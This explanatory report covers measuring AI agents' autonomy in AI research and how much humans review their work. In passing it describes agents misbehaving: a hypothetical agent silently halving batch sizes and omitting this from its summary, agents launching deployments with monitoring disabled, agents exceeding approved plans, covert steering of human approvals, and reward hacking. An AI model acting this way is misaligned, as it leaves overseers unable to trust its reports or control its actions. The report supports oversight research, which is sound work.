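# Measuring how independently AI systems do research inside an AI company, and how much of it people review

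## What is being measured, and why oversight is a separate question from speed

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the work of building and improving AI models. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. Now staff at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic hand much of it to agents, which are AI systems that use tools to run code, launch jobs on the company's computers and direct other agents. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, dates this change at the company to 2025, when its model Claude began to run code instead of suggesting code for an engineer to paste. A company can measure how independently its agents work and how much of their work people check. Both are worth measuring because the agents' work goes into the next generation of models, and faults that nobody catches can end up in those models too.

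### How research runs inside an AI company

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into four stages. Researchers choose an idea, such as a new mix of training text. They design an experiment, which mostly means writing and debugging code and gathering data. They run it, sometimes across many machines at once, and watch for failures. Then they analyse the results and decide what to try next. Code that proves useful goes into the shared codebase that everyone else builds on. Researchers usually submit each change, a unit of edited code or configuration, as a pull request, which is a proposal that colleagues can read and dispute before it is merged (accepted into the codebase).

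The four stages roughly follow Owen (2024), who interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work for *Automation of AI R&D*. All eight expected automation over the following five years to centre on coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or interpreting results. Two years later, that looks about half right. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research work and found growth in every category between January and August 2026, notably in technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

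### One small task, from request to merge

In a hypothetical example, a researcher suspects that a small model would learn better without near-duplicate documents in its training text. She gives the question to an agent on Monday morning.

| Time | What the agent does | Where a person could step in | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Receives the request | Set the goal and the limits | Writes one paragraph |
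| 09:10 | Proposes six training runs: no filter, light filter and heavy filter, each twice | Approve or amend the plan | Approves it at 09:15 |
| 09:15 | Writes the filter, edits a configuration file, runs short tests | Approve each command, or watch the session | Leaves auto-approve on and does other work |
| 10:30 | Launches the six runs | Approve the launches | Nothing further: her approval of the plan covers them |
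| 13:00 | Finds that both heavy-filter runs have crashed, changes a setting, relaunches them | Approve the relaunch, watch, or interrupt | Is in a meeting |
| 18:00 | Compares the results and writes half a page with a chart | Read the summary, or open the logs and check it | Reads the summary on Tuesday |
| 18:20 | Opens a pull request to add the filter to the shared codebase | Review the code before the merge | Reads it for six minutes on Tuesday, then merges it |

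Auto-approve is a setting that lets the agent act without asking a person before each step. The researcher's approval of the plan was a human sign-off, which is a recorded decision by a person that a specific action or class of actions may go ahead. A touchpoint is any moment when a person instructs, approves, corrects, interrupts or inspects an agent. The table has room for seven touchpoints, and the researcher used four.

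Now suppose the agent fixed the crash by halving the batch size, the number of examples a model processes at one time, but only for the two runs that had crashed. The comparison between the heavy filter and the other two settings is then unfair. The change appears in the logs but not in the half-page summary. She merges a filter based on that comparison, and her mistake affects every later model that uses the filter.

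Three measures could describe how independently the agent worked that day. The first is the share of experiments launched without human sign-off, which was two of eight, unless the company counts approval of the plan as covering repeats. The second is the length of unsupervised runs, meaning stretches of agent work between one human contact and the next. The longest lasted a little over nine hours, from 09:15 to 18:20. The third is human review time per AI-produced change, which was six minutes for one pull request. Six minutes may be enough to review a short piece of filtering code, but that review did not help with a fault that was in the logs.

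### Understanding, control and the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI R&D as the extent to which a person or organisation understands the process and exercises informed control over it to get the outputs it wants. The researcher had control, since she could have refused the merge, but she lacked the understanding that would have given her a reason to. An engineer who follows every log but has no authority to stop a job has understanding without control.

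Company procedures cover control better than understanding. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) say they know of no published scheme at a frontier AI company that makes further development depend on evidence that the responsible staff understand what they are building.

The rest of the framework concerns quantity. Oversight demand is how much oversight the work needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to supply it, which takes in expertise, working hours and monitoring tools. Oversight achieved is what actually takes place. The quantity that matters in the end is the difference:

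oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

The formula does not include capacity because a company can have it and not use it, whether to save money or time or through negligence. Capacity sets an upper limit on what the company can achieve.

None of these quantities has a natural unit. Chan and colleagues consider only changes in demand, not its absolute level, because different parties would balance safety against research time differently. A company can look for signs that its gap is growing, such as more faults in merged work, but it cannot measure the gap's size. The three measures mainly describe the oversight achieved. When review time falls from six minutes to two, the gap widens if demand has held steady, but it may not if the agents' code has become reliable enough to need less reading.

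### Why automation could narrow the gap, or widen it

Agents that take over routine coding free their users' hours for checking, though Chan and colleagues note that researchers may instead spend those hours making models more capable, which raises the demand for oversight again. Agents also leave a fuller record than people do, including logs and written reasoning, and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept. AI tools can do some of the checking too, perhaps better than people or at lower cost. Anthropic has some evidence for this from an automated reviewer that reads proposed code changes before they merge. In a retrospective test, the company found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs that got past its engineers and caused past incidents on claude.ai. If agents come to make fewer errors than people, their work will also need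 less oversight.

There are more ways that automating research could weaken oversight. People may struggle to follow the results, for example when they rely on unfamiliar mathematics, and may find AI-made errors harder to notice. A company with capable agents may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the close knowledge of a codebase that comes from working in it by hand. One Anthropic employee, describing the days when everything breaks, wrote, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Fast progress makes people hurry, and it could also leave decisions about dangerous systems to a handful of staff whom hardly anyone can check.

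Despite these reasons to expect less oversight, the work could need more. Agents produce more experiments, code and decisions per hour than people do. They may also err more often because of limited ability, training data poisoned by an attacker, or reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's measure without doing what the task was for. When each new model is a bigger jump than the last, each decision to build one also carries higher stakes.

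Chan and colleagues do not predict whether the gap will widen or narrow. One difference between the two lists of reasons seems important. Most of the reasons for narrowing involve added capacity that somebody must choose to use, whereas the volume of work grows without any such choice. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates from OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures that people review less than 0.01 per cent of agent activity inside those companies. Oversight there therefore depends heavily on the AI monitors that decide what people see. The small share does not prove that the gap is wide, because much of the activity may not need human review.

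### Fast with checks, slow without them

How fast research moves is a separate question from how much of it people review. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used extensive access to the company to judge how much AI was accelerating its research. AP (2026) reported the finding as development at around twice the pace of a year earlier. That figure alone doesn't show how many of the experiments a person approved.

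Two imaginary labs, Alder and Birch, show why oversight is a separate question from speed. Alder has doubled its pace in a year, and its agents launch 2,000 experiments a week. People sign off on 95 per cent of the launches, usually in batches. No agent works for more than four hours without human contact, and reviewers spend an average of twelve minutes on each change. Managers occasionally plant a fault in a pull request to test the reviewers, who usually find it.

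Birch is short of chips. It runs 40 experiments a week and moves no faster than it did last year. Its agents launch every experiment without waiting for a person's approval, and they work through the weekend alone. Changes merge as soon as they pass the automated tests. The one engineer who understood how the lab prepares its training data left in the spring, and nobody has replaced her.

A regulator who had only speed figures would send inspectors to Alder, but one who also had the three oversight measures would start with Birch. An agent at Birch could spoil a dataset on Friday night, and the lab could train its next model on it without anyone having checked the data.

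This does not make Alder safe. Speed still enters the framework through demand, since faster work means more to check and perhaps more at stake in each decision. If Alder's output doubles again while its reviewers' hours stay the same, the average review falls from twelve minutes to six, or else the changes wait in a queue. Pistillo and colleagues explain the pressure to cut human review with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the steps nobody has sped up come to dominate the total time. As agents get faster, cutting the human part therefore shortens a project by a larger share. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which human decisions and reviews take 20, and agents cut the other 80 hours to 8. Halving the human part would have shortened the original project by a tenth, but it shortens the new one by more than a third, from 28 hours to 18.

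In August 2026 OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments after early signs that it had critical hacking ability. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class work in the reinforcement-learning jobs studied fell by 59 per cent. OpenAI says that other models made up most of the difference and that the total hardly changed. Anyone watching only the total would have missed a large change in the conditions under which the company's most capable model could run.

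Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has separate measurements for the share of AI R&D that AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how computing power is allocated. These subjects are connected when someone has to decide how fast development should go. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for labs to adopt common limits on capability and cross each one only once their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. A lab could not keep to these limits without some measure of oversight.

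### Who would use the numbers

The company has the most immediate use for these measurements. Its managers need to know whether human review is keeping pace with what the agents produce, and whether to put more money into safety research and oversight. In Birch's case, the decisions would be routine: whether to switch off auto-approve for large jobs, require someone to read changes to the data pipeline, and replace the engineer who left. In a plain-language summary of their paper, also called *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues add the larger decision of which safeguards a company should introduce once its research passes a given threshold of automation.

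Governments have to decide what companies must report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement, and where to set legal thresholds. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals, because some of the numbers would reveal a company's strategy. Pistillo and colleagues argue that a containment plan may fail in an emergency if its drafters do not know that agents run whole lines of research and that a threat could spread without any staff noticing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends that governments specify in advance which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and give companies incentives to shift resources away from those activities once they exceed a threshold.

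Outside evaluators judge whether a company's account of itself holds up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Evaluators depend on what the company lets them see and publish. In its companion study of acceleration, METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

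## Recording which work came from people and which from AI

To calculate review time per AI-produced change, a company has to know which changes AI produced. Suppose a company's reviewers spend 6,000 minutes in a month on 1,000 changes, all produced by AI. They spend an average of six minutes on each change. If labels mark only 284 of the changes as AI work and the company divides all 6,000 minutes by 284, it gets about 21 minutes per change, which makes review look more than three times as thorough as it was.

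That labelling rate comes from a real project, described in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), in which AI sessions wrote a long computer-checked proof. The sessions made all of the project's 2,778 commits, which are sets of edits saved in Git, the version-tracking system most programmers use. Only 788 commits, or 28.4 per cent, carried any sign of AI. In the early months the agents ran on people's own machines and used their Git credentials, so Git recorded the machine's owner as the author. The team gave the agents their own identities only later.

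### Trailers in commit messages

The simplest label is a trailer, a line at the end of a commit's message such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude". The agent's software adds the line when the agent makes a commit, and anyone can search for it afterwards. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) lists other traces, including agents' own accounts, branch names that begin with an agent's name, and configuration files. In October 2025, the researchers' search of GitHub, the largest public host of code, found about 2.7 million matches for one address that identifies Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

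A trailer doesn't show how much of the commit the agent wrote, and users can remove it. Claude Code lets users replace its trailer with any text, and Cursor, an AI code editor, lets them turn its trailer off (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Agent or Human?*). Microsoft changed the default for crediting its Copilot assistant in three consecutive releases of its own editor. A company that relied on such defaults could record a jump in the share of work credited to AI when nobody's work had changed. Older tools that complete a line as the programmer types leave no trace in the code's history.

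The developers of the Linux kernel tried to make labelling a rule. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* at first required an "Assisted-by" tag naming the agent and model version. In July 2026 the kernel developer Jonathan Corbet circulated a patch, *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026), that cut the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". He mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before accepting patches. By October about 10 per cent of 18,533 commits in the coming release carried the tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), although developers believed AI use was much wider. Many contributors had never heard of the rule, and others ignored it. The documentation no longer contains it. Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch, and a news report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate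 Linux* (2026) says they settled on having contributors explain this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. This helps reviewers but makes AI-assisted work harder to count later.

An AI company can record which work came from people and which from AI more easily than a volunteer project can, because it controls its employees' tools and can refuse any merge that lacks a label.

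### Logs from editors and agents

The company can also collect the record from the tools. The editor or agent reports each edit to a server, with the time, user and model, and the company later matches those reports to merged code. Robbes and colleagues point out that this works where someone controls the deployment, as at companies that build the tools. According to Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu*, Cursor's dashboard matches signatures of individual lines against the lines that people later commit, but only for work done inside Cursor. If a researcher pastes in an answer from a chat window outside Cursor, the dashboard has no AI edit to match.

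Agent logs record commands, failed attempts and relaunched jobs as well as the final code. On their own, they don't show what happened to a draft after the session ended, such as whether a colleague rewrote half of it the following week.

### Tracing each line

Git has a command called "blame" that finds the last commit to touch a given line. As Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) notes, it doesn't show whether a person, an AI or both made the edit. Git AI, an open-source extension that is now part of OpenAI, adds that information in four steps:

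1. After an agent edits a file, the extension compares the file with its last saved state and marks the new lines as AI-written.
2. If a person edits the file between agent runs, it marks those lines as human.
3. At the commit, it attaches a note that assigns ranges of lines to sessions, with the agent and model for each.
4. When someone reorganises the history, for example by squashing several commits into one, it rewrites the note to fit the new commit.

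The last step is necessary because Git notes are attached to particular commits, and squashing creates a new commit. Git AI's developers acknowledge gaps in its support for Git commands, including the one for renaming files and one that rewrites history.

To add up records from different tools, a company needs them in a common format. *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft that Cursor published in January 2026, defines one. Each record lists the files in a change and the line ranges that came from each AI conversation. It can label a range as human, AI, mixed or unknown, name the model and link to the conversation. It can also include a hash, a short code computed from the text, so that a tool can find the same lines after they move. Editing even one character changes the hash, so a tool can't use it to find lines that someone has revised.

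The Agent Trace draft lets implementers decide where to keep the records and what to do when developers combine or reorder commits. It also excludes legal ownership and code quality. A lab could therefore have an accurate record for every line and still not know whether anyone had read the code.

### Guessing afterwards

If nobody kept a record, a company can try to infer the author from the work with a classifier. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) trained one to tell five agents apart. It scored 97.2 per cent on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses. But every pull request in that test came from an agent, so the test didn't measure how well the classifier separates agents' work from people's, which a company needs to do first.

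Horikawa and colleagues tested whether detectors could identify agents' commits with the trailers and other signatures hidden, using 7.8 million commits from 1,226 public repositories. Given one agent commit and one human commit at random, their best detector rated the agent's as more likely to be an agent's work 86 per cent of the time. But agents had made only 5.9 per cent of the commits, so false alarms outnumbered correct flags. In a typical batch of 1,000 commits, 59 would be agents' work. The detector would flag about 88 commits, correctly identifying 29 of the agents' and missing the other 30. Some of the false alarms may be agents' work, since the researchers labelled a commit "human" if they found no sign of an agent.

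The detectors relied mainly on wordiness. A typical Claude Code commit message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a human one in the same repository. When the researchers compared Claude Code's commits with human commits of similar size, the best detector's ranking score fell from 0.86 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Ghaleb similarly found in *AgenTag* (2026) that the code itself added almost nothing to detection beyond the text around it.

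Suppose agents make 900 of 1,000 commits inside an AI company and the detector's error rates stay the same. Nearly every flag would be correct, but the detector would find only about 450 of the 900 agent commits. Companies also use unreleased models, and detectors did badly on agents missing from their training data. The same type of detector scored 0.52 on Claude Code when its training data included none of that agent's commits. A company can use classifiers to choose which unlabelled changes to look into, but it shouldn't use them to produce its denominator.

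### One change, three AI shares

Even a perfect record leaves a choice about what to count. For example, an agent might draft 800 lines of a final 1,000-line change, and a person might write the other 200 and then rewrite 200 of the agent's lines.

| What is counted | Calculation | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 800 of 1,000 lines | 80% |
| Surviving text | 600 of 1,000 lines | 60% |
| Changes with any AI involvement | 1 of 1 change | 100% |

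The choice of tool can determine how much of a change counts as AI work, without anyone deciding how to count it. For the same change, the agent's session log gives an AI share of 80 per cent and a commit trailer gives 100 per cent. Git AI gives 60 per cent, because it credits the lines a person rewrote to that person. Cursor's draft standard would label 600 lines as AI, 200 as mixed and 200 as human, so the AI share is 60 or 80 per cent depending on how the company counts mixed lines.

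For review time per change, "any AI involvement" is the best of the three, because the reviewer has to check the whole pull request, including where human and AI code meet. Once AI has touched every change, this label no longer distinguishes between them, so a company should also store line counts to separate changes that are mostly AI-written from those where an agent fixed a typo. Surviving text is more useful for tracing a fault to the model that wrote it.

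The difference between 80 and 60 also shows that the person rewrote a quarter of the agent's draft. If that rate fell to 2 per cent over a year, the agents might have improved, or people might have stopped correcting them.

The unit of measurement matters as much as the definition. Suppose the same team also merges nine one-line fixes that people typed. AI would then have been involved in 10 per cent of the changes but have written 59 per cent of the surviving lines. This gap is one reason companies' headline shares of AI-written code are so disputed.

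### Work that line counts describe badly

When a person works out exactly what a function should do and an agent only types it, counting lines of code attributes all the work to the agent. The same method puts the AI share at zero if an agent proposes an experiment and a researcher writes the code by hand, even though the AI chose the direction of the research. The second error is worse for oversight because a reviewer who sees a human author has no reason to ask where the idea came from.

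Kernel developers ran into this problem with their tag. In their debate about removing it, one developer asked how much assistance should count, and contrasted a patch that an AI wrote in one go with one that a person had carefully reviewed. Stoakes (2026) quoted another developer, who argued that the useful information was what the AI had been used to do. Konstantin Ryabitsev, replying to Corbet's patch, said he had taught his agent to write "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]" and found it easy. A research lab could instead list the stages of its own work: idea, design, code, run and analysis.

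Copied code inflates the AI share. An agent that moves 300 human-written lines into a new file may appear to have written them, unless the tracing tool detects the copying. Scripts also inflate the share, since an agent can write 20 lines that generate 5,000 more. Cursor's draft says that such output should still count as the agent's, and suggests comparing the files before and after the script runs. For measuring review, it makes sense to record the script and its output separately, because a reviewer would normally read the script and check only a sample of the output.

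Deletions have the opposite effect. If an agent removes a 40-line check for corrupted data, its work leaves no text in the file. Cursor's draft counts a deletion as a contribution, but its records refer to line numbers in the new version, where the deleted lines no longer exist. A company should count lines removed as well as lines added.

Line counts work worst for experiments. In the near-duplicate filter example, the agent spoiled the comparison by halving the batch size for two runs. That change is one number in a configuration file, or perhaps an option typed at launch that never reached the shared codebase. Experiments should therefore be recorded by run. In *A local-first notebook for AI workflows that need an execution trail*, a discussion on Cursor's forum, a developer proposes using Agent Trace for code and keeping a separate manifest for each run, with its identifier, inputs, outputs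 and the result of any check. For research, the manifest should also record who or what chose each setting, and how the settings differ from the plan that a person approved. An analysis needs a similar entry that shows who chose the comparison, who wrote the summary and which runs they left out.

### Who answers for a change

Authorship, meaning who produced the work, is separate from responsibility, meaning who has to explain it and fix it. The kernel developers could not agree on labels for authorship, but their rule on responsibility outlasted the tag. The person who submits AI-generated code must review all of it and take full responsibility for it. An AI agent may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, with which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued during the October debate that what counts is whether developers understand their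 code, whatever tools they use.

A single author field cannot record both who wrote the code and who is responsible for it. In the proof project, 1,990 commits listed only human names. Those people had not written the code, though they may well have been the right ones to answer for it.

In the filter example, the researcher is responsible for the work, although she typed none of it, because she requested it, approved the plan and merged the result. In a larger organisation, one person may make the request, an agent may pass parts of it to other agents, and someone else may approve the merge. A sensible rule is that the requester is responsible for the goal and the limits, and the approver for letting the change in. An agent started by another agent should be recorded under the original requester's name, and scheduled work under the name of the person who set up the schedule. If changes merge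 with no approval at all, as at the imaginary lab Birch, whoever allowed that setting should be responsible for them.

The person named in this field may not have understood the change. If one engineer is named on 200 merges a day, an investigator knows whom to call but has little reason to think the engineer could have caught the fault.

### What to log

Most of these records cost little once the company has set up its tools, because software can fill them in.

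| What to record | Why it is worth the cost |
|---|---|
| A separate account for every agent | A one-off setup prevents the error that hid most of the proof project's AI work |
| Session identifier on each change and run | A few characters connect the result to the full log |
| Requester and approver, in separate fields | Investigators can find the people who answer for the work, even after agents have passed it on |
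| Model version and surrounding software | The company can find everything a faulty model touched |
| AI or human role at each stage, from idea to analysis | It captures influence that leaves no lines of code, for a few seconds' work |
| Lines drafted, surviving and deleted | The company can recalculate its AI share under any definition |
| Settings of each run as launched, and departures from the approved plan | A reviewer can see a change such as the halved batch size without reading the whole log |

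Kernel developers argued most about whether to record the model version. Corbet recalled two reasons for doing so. A court might rule against a particular model on copyright grounds, or a model might turn out to tend to introduce certain security flaws. He wouldn't say whether either would ever prove useful. Critics objected that the names gave software companies free advertising, and a participant in the later debate added that some developers use products whose names are still secret. Neither objection matters much for a company's private records. An AI company also has a stronger reason to record the version, because a model that somebody has poisoned, or that has learned to cheat on its tasks, may have helped to build its successor.

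Tracing every line of experimental code is harder to justify. A lab could trace individual lines only in the shared codebase and rely on session identifiers elsewhere.

Horikawa and colleagues recommend recording attribution at commit time, in a form that survives squashing, such as signed metadata. The company's automated tests can then reject any change that lacks this record. Work of unknown origin should be labeled "unknown", because labeling it "human" by default would hide the AI work the company is trying to count.

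A lab needs to check its labels against the agents' logs. Suppose it has labelled 600 changes as AI-produced and left 400 unlabelled. It draws 100 of the unlabelled changes at random and finds that 15 match an agent session. About 60 of the 400 are probably AI-produced, so the lab should use 660 as its denominator.

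## Counting experiments launched without human approval

Once a company has recorded which runs its agents started, it can work out how many of them a person had approved. The measure is a fraction:

unapproved launch share = experiments that agents started without human sign-off ÷ all experiments

The denominator should include experiments that people launch by hand, so that the measure shows when launching shifts from people to agents. These experiments need no separate approval, because the person who starts a run has decided that it may go ahead. Suppose people launch 400 of a lab's 1,000 experiments and agents launch the other 600, half of them without human approval. Then 30 per cent of all experiments and 50 per cent of the agents' experiments are unapproved. If agents launch all 1,000 a year later and people still approve half, the first figure rises to 50 per cent and the second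 doesn't change.

An experiment counts as approved only if a person signed off on it before it launched. In the near-duplicate filter example, the researcher read her agent's summary on Tuesday, too late to stop anything that ran on Monday.

The best place to count launches is the scheduler, the software that queues jobs on a company's machines. Chan and colleagues suggest a classifier that tags these jobs by type, to show how a company divides its computing power. The same tags could separate experiments from routine data processing. Records from the systems that monitor agents are less reliable, since Pistillo and colleagues cite a case at OpenAI in which agents launched deployments with monitoring disabled. The scheduler can also undercount, because an agent that already has a machine can run ten experiments inside what the scheduler lists as one job.

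### What counts as one experiment

A company can count experiments by job, sweep or study. A job is one submission to the scheduler, a sweep is a set of jobs that try different values of a setting, and a study is all the work on one question. Suppose a person approves a sweep of 60 jobs with one decision, and agents launch 40 single jobs without asking. Counted by job, the unapproved share is 40 per cent. If the sweep counts as one experiment, the unapproved share is 40 of 41, or 98 per cent. Jobs are the best unit for a published figure because the scheduler already separates them, whereas two researchers could disagree about where a study ends.

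One project can produce several counts, depending on what is treated as an experiment. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent at University College Dublin that spent about ten weeks designing an image-recognition model. It submitted roughly 150 training jobs, without individual human approval, to test about 100 hypotheses. About 130 of the jobs ran for five minutes or more. Suppose the lab had a second project with 50 jobs, each of which ran for at least five minutes and tested one hypothesis, and a person approved all 50. The lab's unapproved share would be about 75 per cent by jobs submitted, 72 per cent by jobs that ran for at least five minutes, and 67 per cent by hypotheses.

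Safdar and Saadeldin excluded jobs that crashed within seconds from their count of substantive runs because those jobs used almost no computing power. That makes sense for measuring research effort, but a company measuring oversight should include them, perhaps on a separate line. The agent still took an action that nobody had approved, and even a job that crashes within seconds can do damage, for example by overwriting a file.

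Retries are harder to count. When the scheduler restarts an identical job after a hardware fault, nobody has made a new decision, so the original approval should cover it. When an agent changes something before relaunching, whether the approval still applies depends on the change. AI Engineer's *Autoresearch and Automated Experimentation* offers a usable rule. Fixing a typo may only restore the experiment that the researcher intended, but changing the dataset or the resources creates a different one, unless the plan allowed for it. Under this rule, the researcher's approval in the filter example did not cover the two relaunches with a halved batch size, so the unapproved share is two of eight. A company that ignored all retries would report zero of six, leaving out the launches that spoiled the comparison.

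A company should also report evaluations, the tests it runs on its models, on a separate line. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes Brain Researcher, a platform for analysing brain scans, whose users can turn off human approval for runs that serve only as evaluations. Thousands of short, unapproved evaluations could push the share of experiments launched without human approval close to 100 per cent and hide any change in how the company approves training runs.

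### What counts as approval

One approval can cover a whole class of actions, so a company can report almost any share of its experiments as unapproved unless it states how broad that class may be. Safdar and Saadeldin list all nine human interventions in the Dublin project, beginning with a research brief that set the question and a compute budget and ending with the decision to stop. The unapproved share of runs in that project is 100 per cent if each run needs its own approval, and zero if the brief covers them all.

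People influenced that project a good deal without approving any individual run. They gave the agent access to research papers, moved it to a harder benchmark and, before the last phase, offered it five example directions. The agent's later hypotheses included adaptations of all five.

Other recent systems require approval at points between these extremes. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes software for scientific workflows in which the agent can freely read files and edit the user's own directories, but a person must approve every submission. The developers would let the agent resubmit repaired jobs unattended only if there were evidence that it does so reliably without human correction.

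*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that asks a person to approve a whole campaign of experiments at once. A panel shows which samples the agent may use, the objective, the budget and the method. After the person clicks "Approve", the agent continues without asking again, and software checks each submission against the approved limits.

That check matters because agents don't always keep to a plan. *FARS* (2026), an account of a fully automated research system, warns that an agent given a list of experiments may add others that nobody requested or change the criteria for success. When a batch is approved, the company should therefore count any run that departs from the plan as unapproved.

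A standing budget is looser because it lets agents spend up to a set amount on experiments nobody has described in advance. On the five-level scale in *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open AI model, agents at level three design routine experiments themselves and refer budget changes and major failures to people. At level four, people supply only objectives and resource limits. Physical laboratories use similar limits. For *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), researchers gave a safety agent limits, including maximum voltage and power, before the work began. Such limits can protect equipment or money, but the person who sets them may never see what a particular run is testing.

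Permissions also become outdated. In March, a lab might allow an agent to launch "small tests" at a time when it launches five a day. By October, a more capable model might be using the same account to launch 500 a day. This breaks no rule, but nobody has approved the new model or the higher volume. If the permission named a model version and had an expiry date, someone would have to review it when the model changed or the date passed.

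A fresh approval may be just as weak as evidence of human judgement. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had covert instructions to favour. Some of them would presumably have chosen it anyway, but the result is a reason for caution about treating every approval as an independent judgement. A company can at least flag the worst cases, such as approvals given two seconds after the request or by someone who never opened the plan.

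Sometimes the approver is an AI system rather than a person. In Brain Researcher's autonomous mode, an AI critic or a supervisor that follows a preset policy decides whether a plan proceeds to execution. In *AutoRL* (2026), agents test a proposed change before another agent applies the "approved" version to the main training process. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes a research loop that sends every decision about direction to a program modeled on one researcher's taste. The program may predict that researcher's choices well, but the researcher has not seen the decision and cannot object to it. All three cases are AI approval, and a company that counted them as human approval would understate the share of experiments launched without it.

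### One week, counted by runs and by computing power

A simple count gives every run equal weight, although runs vary widely in size. In the Dublin project, the median substantive run lasted about two and a half hours and the longest about six days. A company can correct for this by weighting each run by its GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one graphics processor, the main type of chip used for AI, running for an hour.

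Suppose a lab runs 1,000 experiments in a week. Agents launch 900 of them without human approval, and people approve the other 100, which are much larger.

| | Runs | GPU-hours per run | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without sign-off | 900 | 10 | 9,000 |
| With sign-off | 100 | 910 | 91,000 |
| All runs | 1,000 | | 100,000 |
| Unapproved share | 90% | | 9% |

The 90 per cent figure measures how often agents start something that nobody has approved. A manager would need it to estimate how many launches a person would have to read if the lab required approval for everything. The 9 per cent figure measures how much of the lab's experimental computing power agents direct on their own, which is more useful to someone worried that agents could carry out a large project without anyone's approval.

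The two figures are also sensitive to different changes. If people stop approving ten of the large runs, the share by count rises only from 90 to 91 per cent, but the share by computing power doubles from 9 to 18 per cent. If people instead start approving 100 of the small runs, the share falls from 90 to 80 per cent by count but only from 9 to 8 per cent by computing power. A lab that published only the share by count could therefore stop approving its biggest experiments almost unnoticed. Neither figure measures harm, since a 10-GPU-hour run that corrupts a shared dataset can do more harm than a 910-GPU-hour run that produces a chart.

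Both figures assume that approval of a single run or a named batch counts as sign-off and that nothing looser does. Readers may prefer another rule, and a developer could let them apply it by reporting each type of approval separately. For the same imaginary week, the report might look like this:

| Type of approval | What a person decided | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single launch | This run may go ahead with these settings | 40 | 36,400 |
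| Named batch | These runs, or this plan, may go ahead | 60 | 54,600 |
| Standing budget | Agents may spend this much by this date | 500 | 5,000 |
| Open-ended permission | Agents may do this kind of thing, with no end date | 250 | 2,500 |
| AI approval | Another AI system may decide | 100 | 1,000 |
| None on record | Nothing | 50 | 500 |

If only approvals of single launches count, 96 per cent of the lab's experiments were unapproved, and they used 64 per cent of the computing power. If approvals of batches and standing budgets also count, the figures fall to 40 per cent and 4 per cent. Counting batch approvals greatly reduces the unapproved share of computing power but hardly changes the share of experiments, because people approved most of the large runs in batches. Counting standing budgets greatly reduces the unapproved share of experiments but hardly changes the share of computing power.

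The developer should also report how many approvals came from people who never opened the plan. Otherwise, the easiest way to improve the figures is to have people approve more runs without reading the plans. For example, if a person had to approve all 900 small runs, the unapproved share would fall to zero whether each approval took two minutes or five seconds. At two minutes each, the approvals would take 30 hours a week, most of one employee's time, compared with 75 minutes at five seconds each.

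### Permission granted and permission used

The launch share describes what agents did in a given week. A company can record what they were allowed to do in what Chan and colleagues call an AI permission list. For each action agents may take, such as starting a training run, changing production code, deploying a model or opening sensitive data, the list gives the default level of human approval, which may be none, and any notable exceptions. One entry might allow agents to start runs of up to 100 GPU-hours without approval, except on the team that trains the company's largest models.

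Chan and colleagues consider these lists one of the easier oversight measures for a company to adopt, because a company that uses agents has already had to decide what they may do. Someone still has to choose which actions to list, collect the permissions from each team and keep them up to date. An entry such as "Agents may run experiments" is too vague to be useful, while one tied to a company's internal software can't be compared with other companies' entries.

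A permission list can overstate or understate how independently agents work in practice. Researchers may keep approving launches by hand after the company has stopped requiring it, perhaps because they don't yet trust a new model. The list would then suggest far more independence than the agents have. Chan and colleagues point out that managers may grant exceptions easily, or that the required approval may be perfunctory, in which case the list would suggest too little independence.

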